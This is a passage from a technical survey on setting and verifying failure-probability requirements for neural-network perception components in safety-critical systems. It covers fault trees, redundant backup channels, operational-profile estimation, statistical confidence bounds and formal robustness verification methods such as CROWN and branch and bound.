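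The chains become branches of a *fault tree*, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a failure of the whole system. *PFL* (Nicoletti et al., 2023) notes that the US aviation and nuclear regulators both require fault trees. The top event is the harm to avoid, here the loss of a safe distance. The basic events at the bottom are failures of individual components, such as a misclassification or a broken propeller. Logic gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate occurs if any event below it does, so for rare events the probabilities roughly add. An AND gate requires all of the events below it, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

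Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aircraft engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware and rely on a rigorous development process for software. He still includes a neural network as a basic event in a fault tree, because random inputs give its errors a long-run frequency. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. An earlier fault tree treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. Pai corrects this because the network can overlook a sign while every part of the system is working normally.

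Once the tree is complete, engineers set a tolerable probability for the top event and try different probabilities for the basic events. They look for the combination that is easiest to achieve in practice, and the probability it assigns to misclassification becomes p_req. If the network cannot meet p_req, they can retrain it or improve another component and repeat the calculation.

### How safe the whole system has to be

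The tree cannot supply the tolerable probability of the top event. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators already use to decide what risk is acceptable:

- *As low as reasonably practicable*, which comes from British law, asks the operator to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would take unreasonable cost or effort.
- *Globally at least equivalent*, which French law requires for railways, asks that a new system be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. American regulators apply a similar test to medical devices.
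- *Minimum endogenous mortality* asks that a new system not add significantly to the risk faced by the people who are least likely to die of natural causes.

The British principle gives no number, because what is practicable depends on the system and on what each improvement costs. A comparison gives a number only if someone has measured the existing system. Many machines that use AI are naturally compared with people who do the same job, and Dong and colleagues considered human divers and the operators of remotely controlled vehicles the most promising benchmark for their machine. But they lacked statistics on how often divers and operators fail, so they could not set the target, and they urged manufacturers and operators to start collecting the data. Without a target for the top event, they also had no p_req to compare with their later estimate of the classifier's failure probability.

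Railways are in a better position, since they keep records of trains that pass red signals. But even with good data on human performance, setting a target takes a lot of judgement. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, start from German road deaths in 2019, which imply at least 250 million kilometres of driving per death. They assume that people will expect automated cars to be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers. They allocate between a tenth and a half of the remaining risk to perception errors, because cars can crash for other reasons too. The target for perception is therefore between one death per 5 billion kilometres and one per 250 billion. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that these factors are ad hoc and call for more research and public debate.

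In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) use a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour for driverless freight trains. They justify this rate by arguing that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. They expect official limits for driverless trains to be no stricter, although railway standards did not yet cover such trains when they wrote.

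### Dividing the target between the network and a backup

How reliable the network must be depends heavily on what else could prevent the harm. Pai's warning system can be fairly unreliable because pilots already watch for the signs themselves. A remote operator would be a much weaker safeguard for the underwater vehicle. *Failure Modes and Reliability Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2025) points out that poor underwater communication prevents operators from promptly learning the vehicle's state.

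Suppose that the railway tolerates a probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand that the train treats a red signal as green. The train carries the signal reader and a backup, a conventional image-processing program that looks for red light in the same image. The train stops if either of them reports red, so the hazard occurs only if both fail:

P(hazard) = P(network fails) × P(backup fails, given that the network fails)

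Tests show that the backup fails on 1 demand in 100. If its failures are independent of the network's, it also fails on 1 in 100 of the demands that the network gets wrong, and therefore

p_req = 10⁻⁵ / 0.01 = 10⁻³

Now suppose that the backup fails on 5 per cent of the demands that the network gets wrong. Then

p_req = 10⁻⁵ / 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁴

The requirement is five times stricter. The backup still fails on 1 demand in 100 overall, so engineers who tested it alone would not notice the difference. The table shows how the requirement changes as dependence grows.

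| Share of the network's failures on which the backup also fails | p_req |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻³ |
| 5% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 60% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100% | 10⁻⁵ |

In the last row, the backup contributes nothing, so the network must meet the whole target by itself. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) says such single-channel designs are unlikely to be acceptable for aircraft functions with moderate or high safety requirements, because it is not clear that current machine learning can meet them.

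The engineers could also use a more reliable backup. If it failed independently on 1 demand in 1,000, p_req would relax to 10⁻², and improving a simple backup may cost less than improving the network. The target of 10⁻⁵ keeps the arithmetic simple but is far too lenient for a real railway. A train that met 20 signals an hour would produce the hazard 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is 2,000 times the rate that Gleirscher and colleagues allow for missed obstacles.

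### Why the network and its backup fail together

Zhao and colleagues describe dividing a target between two channels as an open challenge, because a "hard" demand is likely to make both fail. In the signal reader's invented figures, for example, the 1 per cent of images that show a partly hidden signal cause about 85 per cent of the network's failures. Suppose that the backup fails on 5.7 per cent of these images and on 0.95 per cent of all others. It then fails on about 1 per cent of images overall, but on about 5 per cent of the images on which the network fails, because most of those show a partly hidden signal. This is true even if the two channels fail independently within each group of images.

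The operational profile therefore affects the result twice. With these figures, both channels fail together on about 6 images in a million, which is within the target. On the line with more overgrown trees, the network fails on 3.2 images in 10,000, and the backup also fails on 5.4 per cent of those. Both channels then fail together on about 17 images in a million, which exceeds the target. An engineer who assumed that the channels fail independently would have calculated about 3.5 in a million and approved the line.

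Some causes of failure affect both channels regardless of the weather or the trees. If the box that marks the signal equipment in the image surrounds a signal for the neighbouring track, the network and the backup can both read that signal correctly and still give the train the wrong instruction.

Using a second neural network as the backup may help very little. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on small public image collections and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting parameters. Even the most diverse networks had an error correlation close to 0.60. For two networks with the same low failure rate, this means that each fails on about 60 per cent of the images that the other gets wrong. For the pair to meet a target of 10⁻⁵, each network could fail on at most about 1.7 images in 100,000, compared with about 3 in 1,000 if their errors were independent.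 The researchers could train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but each network then became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same object reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough to match independent channels. These networks failed far more often than a railway would accept, and the correlation may differ for much rarer errors.

### Ways to justify a two-channel design

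Experience with conventional software suggests a rough check on claims about a backup. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports experiments in which diverse systems reduced the failure probability by one or two orders of magnitude on average. One explanation for why the reduction was not larger is that separate developers make similar mistakes on the inherently difficult parts of a problem. With a target of 10⁻⁵, this reduction gives a p_req between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The value of 10⁻³, which assumes independent failures, is at the optimistic end of that range.

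Gleirscher and colleagues propose to measure the dependence. Their design pairs a neural network with a channel that uses conventional image processing, reports an obstacle if either detects one, and relies on a statistical test to establish that the two fail independently. They calculate that three such pairs combined would have a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The calculation requires independence both within and between the pairs, and testing for it takes a lot of data when failures are rare. If the signal reader fails on 2 images in 10,000, engineers would need about 500,000 labelled images to collect 100 failures. The backup would fail on about 5 of those 100 in the dependent case and about 1 in the independent case. The correlation coefficient is zero in the independent case and only about 0.006 in the dependent case. Engineers could collect failures faster by testing on deliberately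 difficult images, but would then have to weight the results by how often such images occur in service.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the need for independent failures if the backup is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. They make the pessimistic assumption that a faulty backup fails whenever the main channel does. The hazard then requires the main channel to fail and the backup to be faulty. Whether the backup is faulty does not depend on which demand arrives, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. An assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the backup is free of faults obtains

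p_req = 10⁻⁵ / 0.01 = 10⁻³

without assuming that hard demands affect the channels separately. The assessor still has to consider whether doubts about the network and doubts about the backup have a common source. A program that looks for red light in camera images is a poor candidate for this argument, because a branch can hide the lamp from any camera. A simple receiver that gets the state of the signal by radio would be a better one, with its hardware failures as a separate branch of the fault tree.

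Zhao and colleagues also mention the *simplex* architecture, in which a simpler classifier, small enough for engineers to verify, takes over when the main classifier's confidence is low. This works only if confidence is low when the main classifier is wrong. The safety layer also protects only the function it checks, a limit that *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) states for a related design. A verified colour classifier would therefore not protect against a box drawn around the wrong signal.

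### Which errors count

Dong and colleagues recommend counting only the misclassifications that matter for safety. For the underwater vehicle, confusing two assets that require the same distance may spoil the inspection report, but it doesn't bring the vehicle too close to anything. For the signal reader, only red read as green counts, and the engineers have to specify whether the failure rate is per signal of any colour or per red signal. If 20 per cent of signals are red, a p_req of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per demand allows the network to misread 1 in 1,000 red signals as green. Applying 2 × 10⁻⁴ to red signals alone would make the requirement five times stricter than necessary.

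The rate at which green is read as red needs its own limit. Because the train stops when either channel reports red, their false alarms add up. If the network reports a false red on 1 green signal in 1,000 and the backup on 1 in 100, the train will stop unnecessarily at about 1 green signal in 90. The railway might then want to switch off the backup, and the network alone would have to meet the target of 10⁻⁵. Pai's first set of requirements covers only missed signs, and he acknowledges that it is too optimistic because it leaves out false detections.

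The network may also cause harm even when it classifies an object correctly, for instance by placing it in the wrong position or recognising it too late. Dong and colleagues develop their reliability argument only for classification and leave localisation, timing and tracking to future work. In a full fault tree, these errors would account for part of the acceptable risk, leaving less for misclassification.

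### What counts as one demand in a video stream

A camera that takes 25 images a second produces hundreds of images of the same signal as the train approaches. If each image is a demand, the engineers need a rule that connects errors on single images to the safety of the whole approach.

Pai works through such a rule for the aircraft warning system. The fault tree allows the network to miss signs with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, which means that it takes 7 misses to cause a failure. If the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of images, independently each time, the probability of at least 7 misses is

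Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

This meets the target with room to spare, and Pai sets the requirement at no more than 10 per cent of images missed.

But successive images are not independent. Glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all of them, a miss rate of 10 per cent per image means the network fails on 10 per cent of occasions, 500 times the target. Pai recognises that the images are correlated and uses the formula only to set the requirements. To verify them, engineers have to test the network on real sequences, because a network that meets the limit on single images could still fail the requirement for whole sequences, which is the one that matters for safety.

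Spacing the images further apart only partly helps. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that images less than one metre apart are probably highly correlated and little correlation remains after ten metres. A train at 125 km/h travels about 1.4 metres between images, so by this rule an engineer might count only every seventh image. But a branch that covers the signal may still cover it ten metres later, and every image of the approach would then show the same difficulty.

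It is safer to define the demand as the event that matters to the railway. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives an example from road traffic, a requirement to identify 80 per cent of the pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. For the signal reader, one demand would be one approach to one signal, however many images the camera takes. The simplest arrangement is for the train to act on a single image of each signal, taken at a set distance. Each image is then one demand, and the p_req of 2 × 10⁻⁴ applies to it directly.

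## Estimating which inputs the component will meet in use

The signal reader fails more often on a line with more overgrown trees, so a limit of 2 failures in 10,000 images means little until the engineers specify which images. They have to estimate the operational profile, which is how often each kind of image occurs in use, before they can compare the network's failure rate with p_req.

The concept of an operational profile comes from conventional software. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes the profile as a quantitative account of how people will use a system. Musa, who worked at AT&T Bell Labs, wanted developers to test each function in proportion to its use, so that if a deadline cut testing short, the most-used functions would have had the most tests. For one telephone service, Musa (1999) assigns probabilities of 0.18 to an answered voice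 call without a pager, 0.17 to an unanswered one and 0.15 to a fax.

Weighting by use matters because some faults hardly ever cause a failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten over the same period.

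Engineers also learned early that a profile can be wrong. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose developers used the operational profile to guide their tests. The system's reliability in beta testing differed from what they expected, which the paper attributes to the profile.

### Why training data have the wrong mix

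Musa's telephone operations form a short list, but nobody can list the images a camera will take. Dong and colleagues warn that training data are usually balanced, so they may not be a good sample of use. Engineers collect similar numbers of examples of each class because they want the network to do well on all of them and may not know the future profile. A collection for the signal reader might be half red and half green, although only 20 per cent of the signals on the line are red. The test set often comes from the same collection and has the same mix.

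Suppose an early version of the signal reader misreads 0.1 per cent of day images and 2 per cent of night images. If p is the share of images taken at night,

pfd = 0.001 × (1 − p) + 0.02 × p

| Night share | pfd | Share of failures that occur at night |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.29% | 69% |
| 30% | 0.67% | 90% |
| 50% | 1.05% | 95% |

A test set with equal numbers of day and night images would give an estimate of 1.05 per cent, over three times the true rate on a line where 10 per cent of running is at night. A test set of only day images would give 0.1 per cent, which is a more dangerous mistake because it underestimates the rate.

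If the test set's mix of day and night images differs from the mix in service, engineers can correct for this by *reweighting*. They calculate separate error rates for day and night, then weight each rate by how often that condition occurs in service. If the timetable changes, they can recalculate with the new shares without testing again. But reweighting can't correct for an unrepresentative mix within a condition. If a camera crew took all the night images at one well-lit station, the error rate on those images may not apply to the rest of the line at night.

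### Estimating the shares from records

The timetable shows what share of running is at night, and weather archives show how often the line has had fog. Cameras on trains in ordinary service can supply the images. Dong and colleagues note that these images need no labels, since the profile concerns only which inputs the component receives. For a new system with no record of use, they suggest starting with data from similar products, adjusting them with expert knowledge and adding simulated or generated images. Each adjustment is an assumption that must be justified in the safety case.

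Shares that come from a short record are uncertain. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, propose a range for each share in their work on systems of cooperating language models. If m of the M inputs in a usage log belong to a condition, its expected share lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is the weight of the assessor's prior belief, measured in inputs. With s = 2 and 30 night images out of 300, the range is 9.9 to 10.6 per cent. A condition that never appears in the log, such as fog, can still have an expected share of up to 0.7 per cent.

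This range reflects only uncertainty about the prior, and the sampling error is larger. Even if the 300 images are independent, they are reasonably consistent with a true night share of about 7 to 14 per cent, which would put the signal reader's pfd between 0.23 and 0.37 per cent.

Engineers also need to recognise each condition from the input or from other records. Tunctürk and colleagues tested a system that reads the official hazard statements for chemicals, and grouped the chemicals by how many statements each one has. That number is part of the correct answer, so they acknowledge that sorting a real usage log would require some feature visible in the input instead. The condition "signal partly hidden" poses a similar problem for the railway, because software that fails to detect such a signal will not count it either.

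### Kernel density estimation

Conditions such as "night" are broad, and the network's error rate may vary a lot within them. *Kernel density estimation* (KDE) needs no list of conditions. It places a small bump of probability on every observed input and adds up the bumps. For inputs that a single number describes, Dong and colleagues give the formula

Op(x) ≈ (1 / nh) Σⱼ K((x − Xⱼ) / h)

X₁ to Xₙ are the observed inputs, K is the shape of the bump (often a normal curve), and h is the bump's width, called the *bandwidth*. If each input has d numbers and the bandwidth is the same for all of them, the formula divides by hᵈ instead of h.

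Suppose five images have brightness 2, 6, 7, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Normal curves give the following density estimates.

| Brightness | Density with h = 1 | Density with h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 0.256 | 0.362 |

The probability that a value falls in a small interval is approximately the density there multiplied by the interval's width. With bandwidth h = 1, the next image has about a 2.6 per cent chance of a brightness between 6.95 and 7.05. The bandwidth matters most where there are no data. Halving it makes the estimated probability of an image of brightness 4 about 200 times smaller, from the same observations.

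Dong and colleagues chose the bandwidth by cross-validation, fitting the density to part of the data and checking how well it predicted the rest. For the points in the Siemens contest, this gave a bandwidth of h = 0.2 on a square with sides of 1. Their cells were 0.004 wide, so each bump spread over dozens of cells. An estimate this smooth can show which parts of the square have more points, but not how neighbouring cells differ.

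They measured the uncertainty with the *bootstrap*, repeatedly drawing a new sample from the data with replacement, refitting the density and recording how much it varied. With the five images above, about a third of the new samples would leave out the dark image, and in those samples the density at brightness 2 would fall almost to zero. But the bootstrap cannot reveal a condition missing from the original data or an error caused by smoothing too much.

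### From images to a few numbers and back

KDE does not work directly on images with thousands of pixels, because even a large collection of images leaves almost all of pixel space empty. Dong and colleagues therefore compressed the images with a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a pair of neural networks. The encoder reduces an image to a few numbers, called its code, and the decoder rebuilds an image from the code. For the underwater vehicle, they reduced the 196,608 values of each image to 8. They fitted KDE to the codes, decoded the codes into images and gave each image a weight based on the density at its code.

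Compression loses detail. The vehicle's rebuilt images, for example, kept the main features of the objects but blurred the background. A railway signal may fill only a few dozen pixels, so a VAE can reproduce the rails and sky well while blurring the lamp. Red and green signals might then have almost the same code. Engineers can check for this by asking people to read the signals in the rebuilt images.

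The density estimate is also rough, because eight dimensions are still a lot for KDE. Even with the best bandwidth, reducing the average squared error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data in one dimension and about 1,000 times as much in eight.

Mapping the codes back to images causes further difficulties. A small change in a code may alter a few pixels in one image and thousands in another, so regions of codes of equal size can correspond to very different ranges of images. The decoder also leaves out the sensor noise and fine detail of a real image, and a single code stands for many real images. The density at a code is therefore a rough relative weight rather than the probability of an image. An assessor can later apply this weight to robustness results.

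None of these steps can correct an unrepresentative collection. Dong and colleagues also applied the method to MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The resulting profiles reflect how researchers assembled those collections, and a postal service that reads handwritten digits might meet a very different mix of inputs.

### Choosing which images to label

Estimating the failure probability requires labels, so someone has to establish the true state of the signal in every test image. *Stratified sampling* saves some of this work. The engineers decide how many images to test in each condition, then weight each condition's error rate by its share in service. The table compares three ways of allocating 10,000 labels for the early signal reader, with a night share of 10 per cent and a true pfd of 0.29 per cent.

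| Scheme | Day images | Night images | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of use | about 9,000 | about 1,000 | 0.054 |
| Equal numbers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.045 |
| Best split | 6,700 | 3,300 | 0.042 |

The best split gives as precise an estimate as a random sample of about 16,000 images. To find that split, the engineers need a rough idea of the two error rates, for instance from a small pilot test.

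*Importance sampling* extends this to individual images. The engineers select image x with a probability g(x) of their choice and multiply each failure by Op(x) / g(x). Under the equal split, they would expect about 5 failures by day and 100 at night. A day failure has a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and a night failure has a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so the estimate is

(5 × 1.8 + 100 × 0.2) / 10,000 = 0.0029

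As Zhao notes, the same tests can then both find faults and estimate reliability. If the weights are correct and every image that can occur in use has some chance of selection, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. A single estimate can still be far from the true value, because one extra day failure changes it as much as nine extra night failures.

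Dong and colleagues mention two sampling schemes designed for neural networks. Li and colleagues (2019) use information specific to machine learning to form the groups for stratified sampling. Guerriero and colleagues (2021) select images using signs that the network may be wrong, which exposes more errors while keeping the accuracy estimate unbiased.

### A bound for tests with the wrong mix

If the network passes every test, reweighting gives an estimated failure probability of zero whatever the shares are, so the assessor needs an upper bound instead. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) gives one for cases where the test profile differs from the operational profile. The paper is about nuclear protection systems, where the conditions are different kinds of plant incident.

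Let qᵢ be the unknown failure rate in condition i, pᵢ its share in service and nᵢ the number of tests, all of them passed. The probability of this clean record is the product of (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ over all conditions. For 95 per cent confidence, the assessor rules out every combination of failure rates that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. Because (1 − q)ⁿ is never greater than e^(−nq), all the remaining combinations satisfy

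Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0

The bound comes from the remaining combination with the highest overall failure probability, Σ pᵢqᵢ. In that combination, all the failures occur in the condition with the most use per test. For a confidence of 1 − α, this gives

pfd ≤ max(pᵢ / nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

Suppose an improved signal reader passes 2,700 day tests and 300 night tests. If 10 per cent of running is at night, the tests match the profile and the bound is 0.1 per cent. If 30 per cent is at night, pᵢ / nᵢ for night rises to 1 in 1,000 and the bound triples to 0.3 per cent. A matching set of 1,000 tests, made up of all 300 night tests and only 700 of the day tests, would give the same bound.

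The bound can increase much more when a rare condition turns out to be more common than expected. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests over five conditions, where the rarest has 6 tests and an expected share of 0.2 per cent. If its true share is 10.2 per cent, the bound rises from 0.1 to 5.1 per cent. An exact numerical calculation gives 4.0 per cent, so the formula is somewhat pessimistic here. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger gives only 0.2 per cent, about a twentieth of the exact bound.

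Only 300 more tests in the rare condition bring the bound for the changed profile back to 0.1 per cent. If a different condition became 10 percentage points more common, the bound could still rise to about 0.23 per cent. Adding 300 tests to each of the five conditions keeps the original bound of 0.1 per cent as long as no share is more than 10 percentage points above its expected value. If the assessor knows only that no condition makes up more than 30 per cent of use, a bound of 0.1 per cent requires about 900 tests in each.

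At 95 per cent confidence, the formula needs at least 3 tests in the condition that sets the bound, or 5 at 99 per cent. With no tests in fog, the assessor has to assume the network fails on every foggy image, which adds the whole share of fog to the bound. The method also assumes that the tests within each condition are independent and representative, and that none of them failed.

### Performance by driving situation

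In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide driving into situations such as "foggy, dawn or dusk", estimate performance in each, and combine the estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurs. They tested an object detector on 10,000 road images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. They measured its recall for people, which is the share of people present that it detects.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
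|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure does not show the poor result in fog. The fog sample included only 22 people, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 45 per cent, but even 45 per cent is well below the recall in clear daylight.

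When Herd and colleagues combined the situations, they again obtained 65 per cent. This was expected because they took each situation's frequency from the same collection. The result does not show how the detector would perform on roads with a different mix of weather. Their measure of uncertainty rose about 21-fold, to a level corresponding to roughly 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. It now allows for the scarce data in some situations and for doubt about how often each one occurs.

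When the situation is uncertain, the method divides each failure between the possible situations. If the system gives rain a probability of 80 per cent, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. Wrong labels distort estimates most where data are scarce. If 22 people from clear daytime images were wrongly placed in the foggy group, that group's estimated recall would rise from 25 to about 44 per cent.

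The number of situations also grows quickly. Ten features with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of them with few images or none. The collection had only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method's estimated recall of 33 per cent for that situation comes entirely from the prior. Herd and colleagues treat such a result as a reason for more testing, and a safety case should not count it as evidence that the detector works.

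### Checking the estimated profile

One check is the *held-out likelihood*, which is the average logarithm of the density that a profile fitted to some journeys gives to images from other journeys. A higher value means a better prediction. In the brightness example, a new image of brightness 4 would score −3.8 with h = 1 and −9.1 with h = 0.5, which is strong evidence against the narrower bandwidth. The engineers should hold out whole journeys, because neighbouring video frames are so similar that almost any narrow bandwidth would appear to predict them well. They can't use the scores to choose between two autoencoders, because densities over different codes are not comparable. The score also does not reflect details that the compression removed.

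New operational data provide a more direct check. Suppose the profile predicts 10 per cent night images, and 150 of 1,000 new images were taken at night. If the images are independent, the difference is more than five standard errors and the profile is almost certainly wrong. But if the images come from 20 journeys of 50 images each, 3 journeys took place at night when the profile predicted 2. Even if the profile were correct, 3 or more night journeys would occur about a third of the time.

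For a system in service, Dong and colleagues suggest updating the density estimate continuously and adding a change-point detector, a statistical test for sudden shifts in a stream of data. A railway would have to allow for the seasons, or the detector would raise an alarm every autumn as the evenings get darker.

A shift in the inputs does not show how much performance has changed, and labels may take weeks to arrive. Some methods estimate performance from the network's outputs instead. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that one common type of these methods tends to overestimate performance when conditions change. The paper proposes comparing the outputs with the mix of labels in the training data. If a signal reader was trained on equal numbers of red and green signals, that comparison could raise a false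 alarm on a line where 20 per cent of signals are red, because correct answers would not match the training mix.

Engineers can set the alarm according to the effect on safety. If the wider system tolerated a pfd of 0.5 per cent from the early signal reader, the formula for day and night would allow a night share of up to 21 per cent. Engineers would then need to update the estimate if the night share rose from 10 to 15 per cent, and to restrict night running until the network improved if the share rose to 25 per cent.

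## Gathering robustness evidence

To prove the signal reader astute around a photograph of a red signal, a program called a verifier must show that the network classifies every image within distance d of the photograph as red. The network computes a score for red and a score for green, and returns the colour with the higher score. If the red score minus the green score is positive for every image in this set, the network classifies them all as red.

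Such a set contains too many images to test them all. Even with only three possible values per pixel, a region of 28 × 28 images would contain about 10³⁷⁴ images. A verifier instead calculates limits on what the network can output.

### A proof on a small network

Many image networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Here is a network with one input, x, and two such units:

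h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(1 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.45

The output y represents the red score minus the green score, so the network is safe where y is positive. The engineers want a proof that y is positive for every x between 0.4 and 0.6.

The simplest method is *interval arithmetic*, which carries a lowest and a highest value through each step:

- 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2.
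- 1 − x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and so does h₂.
- y lies between 0 + 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05 and 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.35.

The lower limit is negative, so the proof fails. Yet the network is safe, because the true minimum of y is 0.05, at x = 0.5. The limit of −0.05 is too low because it combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 0.4. No input produces both values, since h₁ = 0 requires x to be at most 0.5 and h₂ = 0.4 requires x to be 0.6.

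One remedy is to split the range at 0.5. In the left half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so h₁ is always 0. Since h₂ is at least 0.5 there, y is at least 0.05, which proves the property for that half. In the right half, interval arithmetic still gives a lower bound of −0.05 for y, because h₁ can be as low as 0 and h₂ as low as 0.4.

But neither unit's sum is ever negative in the right half, so the verifier can keep both units as expressions in x:

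y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) − 0.45 = x − 0.45

This is at least 0.05 when x is at least 0.5, which completes the proof. Intervals alone would also have worked after another cut, at 0.54. They give a minimum of 0.01 between 0.5 and 0.54, and 0.03 between 0.54 and 0.6.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

*Bound propagation* works by keeping expressions in x. This is harder over the full range from 0.4 to 0.6, where h₁ is zero for some inputs and positive for others, so no single straight line describes it. The CROWN family of methods encloses such a unit between two lines. With z = 2x − 1, h₁ is at most 0.5z + 0.1 on this range and at least az for any slope a between 0 and 1, and the choice of a determines whether the proof succeeds.

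| Slope a | Resulting lower bound on y | Lowest value for x from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 − x | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | x − 0.45 | −0.05 |

With a slope of 0.5, x cancels out and the proof covers the whole range without splitting it. α-CROWN, a later member of the family, searches for good slopes automatically.

In a network with many layers, each enclosure adds some slack, and the final bounds may be too loose even with the best slopes. A verifier can then use *branch and bound*, which splits the problem, bounds each part, and splits again wherever the bound is inconclusive. It can split the range of an input or the behaviour of a unit, separating the cases where the unit's sum is positive and negative. In the small network, the cut at x = 0.5 does both. Image networks have thousands of inputs, and halving the range of one pixel barely tightens the bounds, so verifiers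 usually split units instead. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the tool α,β-CROWN feeds these splits back into bound propagation and processes many parts at once on a graphics card.

The number of parts can grow very fast. Fifty undecided units could produce about 10¹⁵ combinations, although a good bound often rules out many at once. The problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can avoid this growth in every case.

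Given unlimited time, a *complete* method either proves the property or finds an input that violates it (a counterexample). An *incomplete* method may return "unknown", as interval arithmetic did above. Both kinds should be *sound*, meaning they never report a false property as proved. A complete method can also return "unknown" if it reaches a time limit, so engineers often run a fast incomplete method first and use the complete one only on the cases it leaves unresolved.

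Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe an earlier study of aircraft collision avoidance in which a neural network replaced a very large table of manoeuvres. The researchers divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes, ran an incomplete verifier on all of them, and passed the undecided boxes to two complete verifiers. Where no verifier could confirm that the network agreed with the table, the system stored the table's answer and used that. Christensen and colleagues instead checked the network at every point of a fine grid, which needs no verifier but does not cover encounters between grid points. Both approaches depend on a table that gives the right answer everywhere, and railways have no such table for images of signals.

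### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported on eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. The next year's competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of these, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

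The results varied a lot between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Network | Inputs to cover | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 units, 5 inputs | Ranges of aircraft states | 186 of 186 |
| Generated road images | 0.5 to 68 million parameters, 5 inputs | Small ranges of distance and scene | 20 of 21 |
| Small images, short time limit | 0.6 to 1.1 million parameters | Altered versions of known images | 152 of 180 |
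| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, 3,072 inputs | Small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |
| Networks trained for robustness | Seven-layer image networks | Changes of 1/255 to 8/255 in every pixel | 38 of 60 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the second row has 68 million parameters, but only five of its inputs can vary, so there are few directions to search. The competition's largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, had problems ranging from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The benchmark for vision transformers, a common modern design, uses networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters and an accuracy of about 60 per cent, because full-sized versions would be too hard to verify.

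A problem also counts as settled when the verifier finds the network unsafe, and 127 of the 152 answers in the third row were counterexamples. The teams that propose benchmarks may also select problems for their difficulty. For the fourth row, the developers of α,β-CROWN left out every image that a basic form of CROWN could verify, so the 80 per cent is a poor guide to results on an ordinary collection of photographs.

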